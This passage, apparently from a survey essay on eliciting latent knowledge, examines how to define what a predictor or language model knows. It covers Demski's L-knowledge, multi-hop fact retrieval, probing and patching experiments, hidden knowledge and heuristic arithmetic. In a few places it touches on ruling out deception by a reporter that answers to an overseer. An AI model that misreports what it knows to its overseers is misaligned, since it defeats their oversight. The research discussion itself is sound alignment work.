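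$$q(A_1) \le q(A_2) \le \dots \le q(A_n),$$

and so she must be at least as confident in the conclusion as in the starting point, however surprising the conclusion is. Requiring all the obvious inferences at once brings back omniscience.

Their solution gives the agent a separate probability function for each row of the table. As her attention moves along the proof, she moves from row to row, and at each row the next obvious step becomes available to her. If she never moves through the rows, she has no access to the conclusion. This seems a natural description of a language model that gives the right answer only when a prompt leads it through the steps.

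### Demski's three levels

Christiano, Cotra and Xu wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, and one of their worst cases was a predictor whose state takes an arbitrarily large amount of computation to translate. Abram Demski thought that no tractable training method could find the right reporter for such a predictor. He looked for definitions of knowledge that would limit how much the reporter has to compute, and described three levels of difficulty.

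At level 3, the hardest, knowledge includes anything one could infer from the predictor's computation. *ELK Thought Dump* formalizes this with a probability distribution over both that computation and the outside world. Let $\tau$ be the predictor's execution trace, the full record of its computation in one situation. The right answer to a question $X$ is then the probability $P(X \mid \tau)$.

Suppose the trace shows that the predictor knows how someone has set up a long line of dominoes. With enough computing power, one could infer from this how they will fall. The reporter, instead of the agent, therefore has to be logically omniscient. It has to know how the dominoes will fall even if the predictor has never worked it out.

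Demski does not see a reporter that knows more than the predictor as a danger, because it will not leave out anything the predictor knows. The problem is that it might have to simulate the world in arbitrary detail. He considered using a probability distribution that is uncertain about the results of long calculations, but could not say how uncertain it should be to match the predictor. The distribution would also have to cover ways of describing the world that people have not thought of, so building it would require solving much of the translation problem in advance.

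Level 2 requires that a computationally close version of the predictor could report the fact. Demski's example is a book that explains SuperSort, an imaginary algorithm that sorts lists faster than any real one. Someone who owns the book and needs to speed up a program can look up SuperSort and use it, so in a practical sense she knows how to write it. If her copy is encrypted, she will have to try something else, even though the information is on her shelf.

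L-knowledge is Demski's attempt to formalise this. Take a fact that can vary between situations, such as whether the diamond is in the vault, and a program that reads the predictor's trace. The program outputs two bits. The first says whether it can decide the fact in this situation. If it can, the second gives the answer, which must be correct in every situation where the program claims to be able to decide. Let $K$ be the length of the program and $T$ its running time. The predictor has L-knowledge of the fact in a given situation if the first bit is "yes" there and

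$$K + \log T < L.$$

With logarithms to base 2 and $K$ in bits, doubling the running time increases $L$ by as much as making the program one bit longer. Either change doubles the length of a blind search for the program, which runs each of the $2^K$ strings of $K$ bits for $T$ steps and so takes $2^K \times T = 2^{K+\log_2 T}$ steps in total. $L$ is therefore higher for programs that are hard to find as well as for slow ones. But even $L = 100$ would allow a search of around $2^{100}$ steps, and Demski warned that finding the right program might be intractable when running it is easy.

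He also saw a use for L-knowledge in cases where a system neglects what it could have known. The vault's system might register a theft internally but do nothing, because its reward does not depend on it. People might say that it ignored information it could have taken into account, and L-knowledge gives a meaning to "could have". (Demski also conjectured that a system has L-knowledge, for some fairly low L, of any fact that its plans importantly rely on.)

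At level 1, the predictor must also know that it knows. Demski imagines someone who is convinced that water consists of tiny water-demons, but whose predictions about water all agree with ordinary chemistry. A slightly different version of this person could answer questions about hydrogen and oxygen correctly, so at level 2 he arguably knows the chemistry. He is unaware that he knows it, so he does not know it at level 1. The human visual system likewise processes much information that people can never become aware of. Steiner concludes in *Mental Explicitness* that a representation in a system is not necessarily a representation for that system.

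Demski hoped that level 1 would limit the computation needed to find the right translation as well as to run it, and that this might be enough to rule out deception. He had no formal definition of level 1, and the theory of algorithmic knowledge suggests why one is hard to give. In that theory, an agent always implicitly knows whether it algorithmically knows a fact, because its algorithm and data are both part of its state. But Hintikka's logic attributes this implicit knowledge to an agent whether or not the agent can compute it. The water-demon believer has it too, so level 1 would need knowledge that the agent can compute.

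### Calculating a score

A follow-up post by another researcher works through an example. Suppose a program has length 6 and takes 8 units of time to determine whether there is a screen in front of the camera. Then

$$K + \log_2 T = 6 + \log_2 8 = 6 + 3 = 9.$$

Demski's inequality requires the sum, here 9, to be less than L, so the program establishes L-knowledge only for values of L above 9, such as 10. The post describes the result as 9-knowledge, which would be correct if the inequality used $\le$ instead of $<$.

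The post defines the L-score of a question as the lowest L at which an agent has L-knowledge of the answer. This definition also works better with $\le$, because with a strict inequality and fractional values of L, the example has no lowest value (9.1 is enough, but so is 9.01, and so on). Any program that answers the question gives an upper limit on the score, but there may be a shorter or faster program that nobody has found.

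How hard a question is also depends on what one already knows. Adding up all the prime numbers below 100,000 takes a lot of work, but it takes much less for someone who has the sum of those below 99,000 and is trivial for someone who has the sum of those below 99,999. The post therefore measures the score from base knowledge, the answers that require only retrieval. A person's base knowledge includes the capital of Canada and the product of 2 and 4, while a reporter's is whatever the reporter can read directly from the predictor. The diamond's position and the vault's boundaries would be base knowledge, and the score for "Is the diamond inside the vault?" would reflect only the work of comparing them.

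To find an upper limit for a harder question, one can break it into smaller questions until base knowledge answers them all. Suppose the overseer wants to know whether the diamond is in the vault with the door locked. The numbers here are made up:

| Step | Length | Time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the diamond in the vault? | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| Is the door locked? | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Combine the two answers | 3 | 4 | 5 |

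Adding the scores gives 20. Adding the lengths and the times separately first gives a better estimate, $13 + \log_2 16 = 17$. Even this may be too high, since a single program for the whole question might skip some of the work.

Limits of this kind help with one question at a time. There is always a more complicated question, so no single limit works for a reporter that has to answer every question. The post suggests settling for a reporter that honestly answers a finite list of questions. For the vault, the list might contain the question about the diamond and a few others to clarify unusual cases.

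However, base knowledge brings back a problem that L-knowledge was meant to avoid. The post treats retrieval as taking essentially no computation, but does not try to say exactly where retrieval ends and calculation begins. A definition based on the amount of computation was supposed to replace that line between represented and merely computable facts. Jack's memory also shows that a fact can be easy to retrieve for one question and out of reach for another.

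### Problems with L-knowledge

The program needs the first of its two output bits, which lets it decline to answer. If it had to answer in every situation, the predictor could know where the diamond is only if the predictor's trace always determined the answer, even when the predictor had no relevant information. Considering only one situation would be worse, because either the program that always outputs 1 or the program that always outputs 0 would be right, so the predictor would know everything with almost no computation. Halpern, Moses and Vardi had this problem with their two trivial algorithms and solved it by putting the algorithm inside the agent, whereas Demski requires an outside program to be right whenever it answers.

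His requirement does not help with facts that never vary. The number 83 is prime in every situation, so a program that always outputs "yes, 1" is always right about it, whatever the predictor is doing. Similarly, a program can give the product of 26 and 37 by printing 962, which takes about 10 bits plus a little overhead. A test of whether a model can multiply has to use a product that varies, such as the product of the two numbers in the prompt.

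Demski found another loophole himself. A program can recognise one situation by some feature of the trace, output an answer its author wrote into it, and decline to answer in every other situation. Suppose recognising the situation takes a score of 40. Then for L slightly above 40, the predictor has L-knowledge of every fact about that situation, including the colour of a passing guard's socks, even if it has no information about them. Demski could accept this as another case of a reporter knowing too much, but it makes a low score for a single situation weak evidence that the information came from the predictor.

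The definition can also be too strict. A program that reads the diamond's position correctly 95% of the time does not establish L-knowledge, because some of the answers it gives are wrong. Probes are rarely perfect, so most of what they find would not count. Demski mentioned a relaxed version that would require only a certain percentage of correct answers, but did not develop it.

Halpern and Pucella (2005), in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, study algorithms that use randomness and may give wrong answers, and they treat each answer as evidence. The same reasoning applies to a probe. Suppose that thieves take the diamond in 100 out of 10,000 situations, and that a probe is right 95% of the time whether or not the diamond is there. It will report 95 of the thefts, but also 495 thefts that did not happen. An alarm is therefore evidence of a theft, since it raises the probability from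 1% to about 16%, but it isn't enough for the overseer to know that the diamond is gone.

L is still hard to choose, because multiplication gets steadily harder as the numbers grow, and there is no point at which a model goes from knowing the answer to not knowing it. A powerful AI system might also do instantly what takes a person several minutes. The follow-up post says that knowledge comes in degrees and that the exact formula is unimportant as long as longer and slower programs get higher scores.

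The formula does matter once the programs are realistic. A probe that reads a fact from 4,096 activations and stores an 8-bit number for each uses 32,768 bits for those numbers alone. Unless they have a much shorter description, L has to be above 32,768 for the probe to establish any knowledge. Trial division on RSA-2048 scores far lower, even with a generous allowance for the length of the program. The smaller factor is below $2^{1024}$, so the search takes at most about $2^{1024}$ divisions, and the logarithm of its running time is not much more than 1,024. A threshold high enough for an ordinary probe would therefore also imply that a predictor knows the factors of any such number in its trace. The encrypted book would probably count as known too, since trying every 256-bit key adds only about 256 to the score.

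Separate limits on length and running time would exclude the impossible searches and still allow the probe. Base knowledge could instead include whatever a simple probe can read. This would allow a much lower L, but what counts as the model's knowledge would then depend mostly on the choice of probe.

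## What language models work out in one pass and what they need written steps for

A language model's design limits how much computation it can do in a single forward pass. The model splits text into tokens and runs them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new activations for every token, using the previous layer's activations for that token and the ones before it. The model processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, so it can do a lot of work at once. But a step that needs the result of an earlier step has to happen in a later layer, so the number of layers limits how many steps can build on one another.

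Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available model used in several of the experiments below, has 28 layers. If it works something out in layer 25, only the last three layers can use the result. Layer 5 cannot use it even when processing a later token, because layer 5 only reads from layer 4. But once the model has written 780 as a step in calculating 26 × 37, the number enters the first layer as new tokens, and all 28 layers can build on it. In principle, a chain of thought of 100 tokens allows for up to 2,800 layers of successive computation.

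Written steps provide more than extra depth. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, distinguishes the meaning of the written text, the hidden states behind it, and the additional computation itself. Most experiments change all three at once, so a better score does not show which one mattered. Wang thinks the evidence so far favours the view that reasoning happens mainly in the hidden states and that the text is a partial report of it. If so, a model may represent a fact well before writing it down.

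### From Toronto to Ottawa

Suppose a prompt reads "The capital of the country where the city of Toronto is located is". To answer in one pass, a model has to retrieve the fact that Toronto is in Canada, then use it to retrieve the fact that Canada's capital is Ottawa. Researchers call each retrieval a hop and the item that links them the bridge entity. Here the bridge entity is Canada, which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

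In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Shalev Merin (2026) traced questions of this form through Qwen2.5-7B by patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. Replacing the activations at the last token of the city's name with those from a city in another country, between layers 4 and 12, switched the answer to the other country's capital in 82–84% of prompts. If the new activations came from Lyon, the model would usually answer "Paris".

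The activations for Lyon carry much more than its country, so Shalev Merin also swapped only the part that distinguishes one country from another. This changed the answer in 79% of pairs across 1,038 cities that the model knew, compared with 85% for swapping everything at that token. Swapping a random part had almost no effect. The model therefore represents Canada in its early layers while it processes "Toronto", and later computation uses that representation.

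From layer 12 onwards, the country is also readable at the last token of the prompt, with 92–100% accuracy. But replacing all the activations there made no difference to the answer, at least up to layer 20. Many probing studies look only at this token, where the answer begins, so in this case they would find Canada in a place where the model was not using it.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, measured when models retrieve the second fact in a two-step question. Shi recorded a model's representation of an item, such as a country, in a neutral sentence and patched it into a question that only described the item. This raised the share of correct answers from 3–6% to 20–26%, or 60–90% of the share when the question named the item. The patch worked only in the early and middle layers. Qwen2.5-7B had mostly finished reading the bridge entity (the item that links the two facts)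 by layer 24, and blocking access to it from that layer on preserved at least 90% of the model's correct answers.

The process can fail in several ways. The model may lack one of the two facts. It may identify Canada so late that too few layers remain to look up the capital. Or it may identify Canada early enough, but represent it in a form that later layers cannot use.

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reproduced the last kind of failure in small eight-layer transformers trained from scratch on invented facts. During training, the models saw every fact on its own, but saw only some facts combined into two-hop questions. They learned to answer new two-hop questions as long as the second fact had already appeared as the second half of another question. If that fact had only appeared on its own, they stayed near chance, however long they were trained.

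The models had identified the bridge entity by layer 5, so the problem was in the layers above. When a model recalls a single fact, the lower layers find the answer by layer 5, and the upper layers only turn it into output. Training on single facts therefore doesn't teach the upper layers to look up facts themselves, and the second fact was stored in the lower layers, out of reach of the second hop. When Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers to look up facts from activations instead of words, the models got much better at the two-hop questions they had failed. Running the layers twice also worked, because the second hop could then use the same layers as the first.

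Models do not always retrieve facts in order. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, turned activations from Llama 3 8B into text and found that on four-hop questions, the final answer was often readable at an earlier layer than the first bridge entity. On average, the answer emerged around layer 4 and the first bridge entity between layers 5 and 6. They found no such reversal on two-hop questions. They attribute the reversal to the lower layers recalling many associated items at once and the upper layers selecting among them. If so, a correct answer may come partly from association and does not prove that the model went through the intermediate facts. They also cite earlier work in which models still answered some multi-hop questions after researchers had removed the first fact.

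### How often known facts combine

In 2023, Zhong and colleagues published MQuAKE, a set of multi-hop questions that test whether language models can combine facts. Shi and Liu and their colleagues both used it. In 2024, results from Yang and colleagues suggested that language models can sometimes combine two facts without writing out the steps. Balesni and colleagues found that models that had learned facts through fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of texts, could state each fact but could not combine them without a chain of thought. The researchers called this the two-hop curse.

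The percentages in the table are calculated from Liu and colleagues' counts for facts that models learned in ordinary training. The table covers only cases where the model answered all the single-fact questions correctly, so a missing fact cannot explain a wrong answer to the combined question.

| Facts to combine | GPT-J 6B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 233 of 531 (44%) | 609 of 1,029 (59%) |
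| 3 | 133 of 499 (27%) | 330 of 807 (41%) |
| 4 | 42 of 220 (19%) | 275 of 672 (41%) |

Shi found similar results for combining two facts. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters combined facts from their own knowledge in 51–55% of cases. Shi then taught the models new facts, for example that a person was now a citizen of Japan, and asked for the head of state of that person's country. The models could state the new fact 97–100% of the time, and the original models had known 86–91% of the second facts. Yet after learning the new facts, the models answered the combined questions correctly only about 30% of the time. In a quarter to a half of their errors, they answered with the bridge entity, such as "Japan".

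When Shi patched the original model's representation of Japan over the activations for "the country she is a citizen of", Qwen2.5-7B went from 21–28% correct to 54–55%, depending on how Shi had taught it the fact. The improvement was smaller in the other two models. So Qwen could still do the second hop, but fine-tuning had taught it to output "Japan" in its last layers while its middle layers still represented her old country. Shi then trained models to represent the new country where the second hop uses it, and they combined the new facts in 62–71% of cases, more often than they combined facts they already knew.

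These experiments show that the requirement that the rest of the computation can read a represented fact is ambiguous about how much of the computation must be able to read it. In the fine-tuned models, only the part that produces the next word could read the new citizenship. An overseer who asked about the citizenship directly would conclude that the model had learned it, but if they tested its consequences, they would mostly find the model still using the old fact, much as with the edited GPT-J and the Eiffel Tower.

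Combining facts can be hard for a model even when all of them are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, then tested them on birth years. The prompt gave the birth years of three people, said that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked for the birth year of one of the second three. No model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. Birth years offer few associations that a model could use, which may be one reason these results look so much worse than those for capitals and heads of state. All the models in these tests are small by current standards, so their scores are a poor guide to what the largest models can do in one pass.

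### Intermediate results in arithmetic

Suppose Maya has 30 stickers, gets 30 more and uses 13. The answer is 47, and a person would normally compute 60 first. To find out whether a model also computes 60 when it answers directly, researchers have often trained a probe on the activations where the answer begins. They took the probe's success as evidence that the model had computed the intermediate value, and its failure as evidence that the model had not. Shalev Merin found that both inferences are unreliable.

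The evidence about failed probes comes from testing them on a digit in the question, a value the models certainly had access to. Shalev Merin made ten copies of each question that differed only in that digit, so any difference in the activations at the end of the prompt had to come from it. A probe that used the differences between the copies identified the digit 79–88% of the time on average in three models and at least 92% of the time in a fourth. A standard probe, which uses one prompt at a time, identified it 12–27% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Even with 45,000 training questions, the standard probe's accuracy never exceeded 52%.

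The digit was therefore present in activations where an ordinary probe could hardly find it. If a model gets a two-step question wrong in one pass, that shows only that it did not use the necessary information in its output. It may still have represented the intermediate value, or even the answer, in a form that its later layers did not pick up. In the two-hop experiments, models that gave the wrong capital had often represented the intermediate value, Canada or its equivalent.

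Successful probes are ambiguous because everything in the prompt leaves a trace in the activations. When Shalev Merin compared copies, a colour word in an irrelevant sentence was readable at the end of the prompt 99–100% of the time. If the activations contain traces of both of Maya's 30s, a probe can learn to add them, so the sum may have been computed by the probe rather than the model.

Shalev Merin therefore distinguishes three possibilities. The activations might contain only copies of the inputs, a general mixture from which many combinations can be read, or the computed value. To rule out copies, a probe on the activations has to predict the intermediate value better than a probe given only the digits, each encoded separately. To rule out a mixture, the story can be changed so that someone takes stickers from Maya in the first step instead of giving them to her, which makes the intermediate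 value $a-b$ instead of $a+b$. With a mixture, both would be about equally readable in either story. If the model computes the value, $a+b$ should be more readable in the original story and $a-b$ in the changed one.

After removing what the copies explain, let $S_+(x)$ be the share of the remaining variation in the activations that a value $x$ explains in the addition stories, and $S_-(x)$ the same for the subtraction stories. The test compares the value that each story needs with the one it does not need:

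$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(S_+(a+b) - S_+(a-b)\big) + \big(S_-(a-b) - S_-(a+b)\big)\Big].$$

Both differences must be positive, and $I$ must be at least 30% of $N$, the average share of the needed values. Shalev Merin set this threshold with 420 simulated mixtures, none of which reached it.

The main test case was Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs its layers up to four times before each token. Just before it wrote the last digit of the answer, the sum explained 0.6% of the remaining variation in the addition stories and the difference 0.4%. In the subtraction stories, the difference explained 0.8% and the sum 0.1%. This gives

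$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.2\% + 0.7\%) = 0.45\%, \qquad N = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.6\% + 0.8\%) = 0.7\%,$$

so $I$ is about 64% of $N$, well above the threshold. The activations do follow the operation, but the signal is tiny. It could also come from the answer itself, since a model that had already found 47 and still had a trace of 13 would show the same pattern as one that had computed 60. Swapping the part of the activations that carries the intermediate value changed the written digit in only about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for a random part and 91% for the part that carries the answer. Whether Ouro uses the value remains open.

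Kudo and colleagues claimed that language models work out intermediate results only while writing a chain of thought. Shalev Merin tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with problems such as $b = 2 + 3$, $a = 9 - b$, which the model answered correctly 69% of the time without written steps. If the model computed $b$ first and carried it forward, at least one of the five tokens between the equation for $b$ and the answer should hold its value. Shalev Merin replaced all the activations at those tokens with activations from a second problem. The two problems were chosen so that carrying over $b$ from the second would lead to an answer that neither problem has. That answer appeared in 0.2–0.3% of pairs. Replacing the activations at one of the original digits produced it in 88–90%.

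So the model does not seem to carry $b$ forward as a separate value. The original digits kept affecting the answer until about layer 23 of 28, which suggests that the model computes the answer late, directly from the digits, possibly by looking up a memorised combination. In a further test, 8% of answers changed when the two problems had different answers, so the model may still carry forward a weak signal that depends on $b$. Even so, a model that correctly answers a two-step problem may never have represented the middle step as a separate fact, and a reporter that looked for $b$ might find nothing to translate.

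Models trained to replace written steps with hidden steps of computation may not need those hidden steps. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 in this way on logic puzzles of the form "every dax is a wug". It got 99% right, and still did when they removed the hidden steps, because it had found the answer in its first pass and then copied it through the later ones. A two-layer model that they trained from scratch did need the hidden steps, and its accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8% without them.

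Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, found that intermediate results were also readable in comparison models without the feedback loop that was supposed to produce them. In one model, removing the hidden steps made almost no difference on the puzzles but cut arithmetic accuracy from 35.7% to 7.7%. Whether a model needs its extra steps evidently depends on the task as well as the training, and readable intermediate results don't show whether it needs them.

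### Stored facts that a model cannot produce

A model can also fail to produce a single fact that it has stored. The best-known example is the reversal curse, which Berglund and colleagues described in 2023. A model that has learned a fact in one direction often cannot answer a question in the other direction. For example, it may know that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but be unable to say which famous band played its first gig there.

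The Oasis example comes from Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, who tested 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They asked each question eight times and calculated the share of correct answers, $g(q)$, leaving out answers that they could not grade. A fact counts as encoded if the model gets it right more than half the time on at least one of two prompts that recreate the original passage up to the fact. It counts as known only if the model gets it right more than half the time on all four ordinary questions, two in each direction:

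$$\text{encoded: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for some } q, \qquad \text{known: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for every } q.$$

Suppose a model correctly says where Oasis first played seven times out of eight, but names the band only twice out of eight when asked who first played at that venue. It may have encoded the fact, since that requires reliable answers to only one form of the question, but it does not know the fact, since that requires reliable answers to every form.

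GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts tested, but could not recall 25–33% of them without a chain of thought. They had the most trouble with rare facts and reverse questions, although in multiple-choice tests they recognised the answers to reverse questions just as well as the answers to direct ones. With written reasoning, models recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly.

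Calderon and colleagues did not allow written reasoning in the encoding test because they wanted to measure storage, not inference. But the two-hop experiments show that a model can infer some things in a single pass, even without written steps, so the model may have inferred a few of the facts counted as encoded from the passage.

*Inside-Out* measures the gap between stored and expressed facts from the inside. Its definition of knowledge starts from a question with a set of correct answers $A$ and a set of plausible wrong ones $B$, and a method $S$ that scores every answer. The model's knowledge is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

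$$K = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (a, b) \text{ with } S(a) > S(b)}{|A| \times |B|}, \qquad a \in A,\ b \in B.$$

One example is the question of which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. The researchers compared two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs. They scored each answer by how likely the model Gemma 2 9B was to produce it. "Volvo" scored higher than three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" scored higher than none, so $K$ was 3/8. When they instead asked the model whether each answer was true and scored it by the probability of "True", $K$ rose to 5/8. A probe on the model's activations ranked all eight pairs correctly.

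The first two methods are external, since they use only the model's output probabilities, and the probe is internal. Hidden knowledge is the amount by which the internal score exceeds the best external one. Over about 1,700 questions and three models, the internal score was on average 40% higher in relative terms. The gap was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama, and 12.5% in a smaller experiment with the larger Qwen3-32B.

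In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts and the researchers had to add it to the list themselves. This is strong evidence that a model can store an answer and still fail to produce it in a very large number of attempts. But the correct answer was in the model's input when the probe judged it, so the test is closer to recognition than to recall, and the model may have worked out that the answer fits only after seeing it. The probe is unlikely to have supplied the facts itself, because its training data contained none of the people, companies or books in the test.

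Written reasoning can help models recall some of these facts. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested models whose reasoning could be turned on or off, using mostly simple questions that needed only one fact. Every model did better with reasoning on, and the advantage often grew when models had up to 100 attempts per question. Reasoning did not help more on multi-step questions than on simple ones, so the gain came mainly from better recall.

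Part of the gain from reasoning came from additional computation alone. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy still rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. More filler helped only up to a point, about 2,000 tokens on the first set. Filler chosen in advance gives the model more positions to compute in, but it cannot carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom, so it doesn't deepen the computation as real reasoning does.

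The rest of the gain came mostly from related facts that the model recalled along the way. When the researchers extracted these facts, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning switched off, the model still showed most of the improvement. But a model that made up facts while reasoning was more likely to get the answer wrong. By default, models do not always recall facts as well as they can. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), telling GPT-OSS-20B to think step by step added 1.1 and 1.3 percentage points on two sets of factual questions.

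A model's need for written steps is weak evidence that a fact was merely computable, because the steps may either derive something new, as when the model multiplies 26 by 37, or help it find something it had already stored.

### Budgets

When a model reasons in writing, its design doesn't determine how much computation is enough, so someone has to set a budget. For example, a model might solve 2 of 50 open mathematics problems within a fixed budget per problem, and 5 with further attempts.

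The model starts each run with the same weights and presumably represents a great deal of relevant mathematics, such as definitions, theorems and methods of proof. It presumably does not represent a problem's solution unless that solution was in its training data. If knowledge includes whatever a model can derive within the fixed budget, this model knew the answers to 2 problems before it started, or 5 if all attempts are included. With no limit on the budget, it would know every answer that follows from the mathematics it represents, as an agent does in Hintikka's logic.

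Chance makes the count less definite still. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and that attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

The model is the same before each attempt, so a single failed run is weak evidence about what it could have derived. A probability of success for a given budget, in the spirit of Klassen's levels of effort or Demski's L-knowledge, is more informative. But it would still measure what the model can produce, not what it represents. A model can have some chance of solving an open problem even if it did not represent the solution beforehand. In another case, a model never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, although a probe could pick it out as the right answer.

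## Knowledge spread across heuristics

Some facts, such as a country's capital or the maker of a bus, are small enough for a model to store in one place. A general habit or law may have no single location. For example, Dennett described a chess program that brings its queen out early without having a rule for doing so.

In 1982, Dennett distinguished three ways a system can represent something, which Spitzer (2016) illustrates in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*. An explicit representation is a physical item that the system can interpret and use, such as a stored sentence. An implicit representation is anything that follows logically from the explicit ones. A system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "all donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears. A tacit representation is part of how the system works. Dennett's example is a pocket calculator, which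 answers 2 + 2 with 4 without looking up a rule, because engineers designed its circuits to conform to the rules of arithmetic. A calculator that looked up every sum in a stored table would represent the same sums explicitly.

The program's habit of bringing its queen out early is not explicitly represented, and it does not follow from anything the program stores about the position of the pieces. The remaining category, "tacit", fits only loosely. Spitzer defends tacit representations with Dretske's account, which requires a representation to carry information and to have the function of carrying it. The calculator's circuits meet both conditions, but the chess program's habit is an accident. Training can give a network habits of both kinds, because it strengthens whatever improves the network's score but can also leave behind side effects.

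Cummins warned against looking only at a program's text. The text might contain a general instruction to bring out the highest-rated piece in certain conditions, and the running program would then construct the goal of moving the queen. That goal would be explicit for a while, although no line of code mentioned queens. The corresponding mistake with a neural network would be to search the weights and ignore the activations.

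If no such goal ever appears, the information may lie in the order of the program's steps. Suppose a program that finds faults in circuits tests the capacitors only after confirming that the power supply works. Once it reaches the capacitors, it carries the information that the power supply is fine, even if it has not recorded this anywhere. Information can also lie partly in the surroundings. Directions that consist only of left and right turns lead to a particular house, but nobody could work out where the house is from the directions alone. Similarly, a chess program might have such poor tactics for controlling the centre that good opponents always force it to protect its knights with its queen.

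Cummins did not count any of this as belief. Even a program with the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen" would only execute the rule, much as a rubber band executes the rule "if pulled, stretch". To believe the rule, the program would need a representation of it that could serve as a premise in reasoning and change in response to evidence.

### A chess program with three rules

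Rules that never mention a habit can still produce it. Suppose a chess program gives each possible move a score, using three rules about the piece that would move:

1. Add 1 point for each empty square the piece could go to next.
2. Add 3 points for each enemy piece or pawn it would threaten.
3. Subtract 10 points if the enemy could capture it immediately.

The program plays the move with the highest score. Suppose it has White, and both sides have started by moving the pawn in front of the king two squares. These are the scores for some of White's next moves:

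| Move | Empty squares in reach | Enemies threatened | Open to capture | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen to h5 | 10 | 3 | No | 19 |
| Queen to g4 | 12 | 2 | No | 18 |
| Queen to f3 | 14 | 1 | No | 17 |
| Bishop to c4 | 8 | 1 | No | 11 |
| Knight to f3 | 4 | 1 | No | 7 |
| Pawn to d4 | 1 | 1 | Yes | −6 |

The three best moves all bring out the queen, and no move by another piece scores more than 11. If Black replies to White's first move with a knight that guards h5, the best move is queen to f3, with 16 points.

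None of the rules mentions the queen or the stage of the game. The habit arises because the queen has a longer reach than any other piece and can move out as soon as the king's pawn has moved. It does not depend on any one rule. Without the first rule, queen to h5 still scores highest, with 9 points. Without the second, queen to f3 scores highest, with 14, and without the third, queen to h5 still leads with an unchanged 19. A programmer could not stop the habit by deleting one rule and would have to add one, such as a penalty of 10 points for moving the queen in the first ten moves.

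### Arithmetic from many narrow rules

The toy program's rules are heuristics: they work on a limited range of inputs and do not state the general fact they exploit. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) reports that language models can do arithmetic in a similar way. The study examined four models that are now old, including GPT-J and two sizes of Llama 3. The prompts were bare arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =", and the models had to answer immediately. Most of the analysis concerned Llama 3 8B, which treats each whole number up to 1,000 as a single token.

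The researchers first patched in activations from other sums to find which parts of the model mattered. A few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, copied the two numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt. From the middle of the network onwards, neurons at that position produced the answer. Each neuron becomes active for certain inputs and then raises or lowers the scores of certain output tokens. About 200 neurons per layer, 1.5% of the total, were enough to do the sums.

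Nikankin and colleagues could match 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each arithmetic operation to a narrow rule. One neuron became active for subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, while others responded to properties such as whether the first number was even.

Together, such rules can single out the answer to 226 − 68 without any neuron having to do the subtraction. Suppose, as a made-up example, that one neuron favours answers from 150 to 180, another favours answers from 140 to 160, and a third favours answers that end in 8. The numbers 148 and 168 each get support from two neurons, but only 158 gets support from all three.

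If the model relies on many overlapping rules, removing one should do limited damage. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the sums it covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. The other rules still supported the right answer, and some neurons had not responded to every sum they should have covered. Switching off neurons from several rules that applied to a given sum did much more damage than switching off the same number of neurons from rules that did not apply.

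On average, the sums the model got wrong had more relevant neurons than the sums it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of them. But the neurons' combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker on the sums it got wrong. The researchers also checked earlier versions of one model, Pythia 6.9B, in case it had started with a proper method and lost it. They found that it had used mainly heuristics since early in training.

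These results are limited because the researchers chose the categories of rules themselves, and they note that models that read numbers digit by digit might work differently. Still, if a model like Llama 3 8B answers 26 × 37 correctly, it may contain many partial rules that happen to agree on 962, rather than a general rule of multiplication that a reporter could translate.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

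Accurate predictions can make it look as though a model has learned a general law. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. In solar systems it had not seen before, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. The researchers wanted to know whether it had also learned Newton's law of gravitation, which had generated the orbits:

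$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

Here $F$ is the force between a planet and its sun, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them, and $G$ is a constant.

Vafa and colleagues tested how the network extrapolates, because a learner given only a few examples has to fill in the rest, and how it does so shows which patterns it favours. They trained the network further to output the force on a planet, using 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples. A network that already worked with forces should have learned this easily, but this one gave poor answers.

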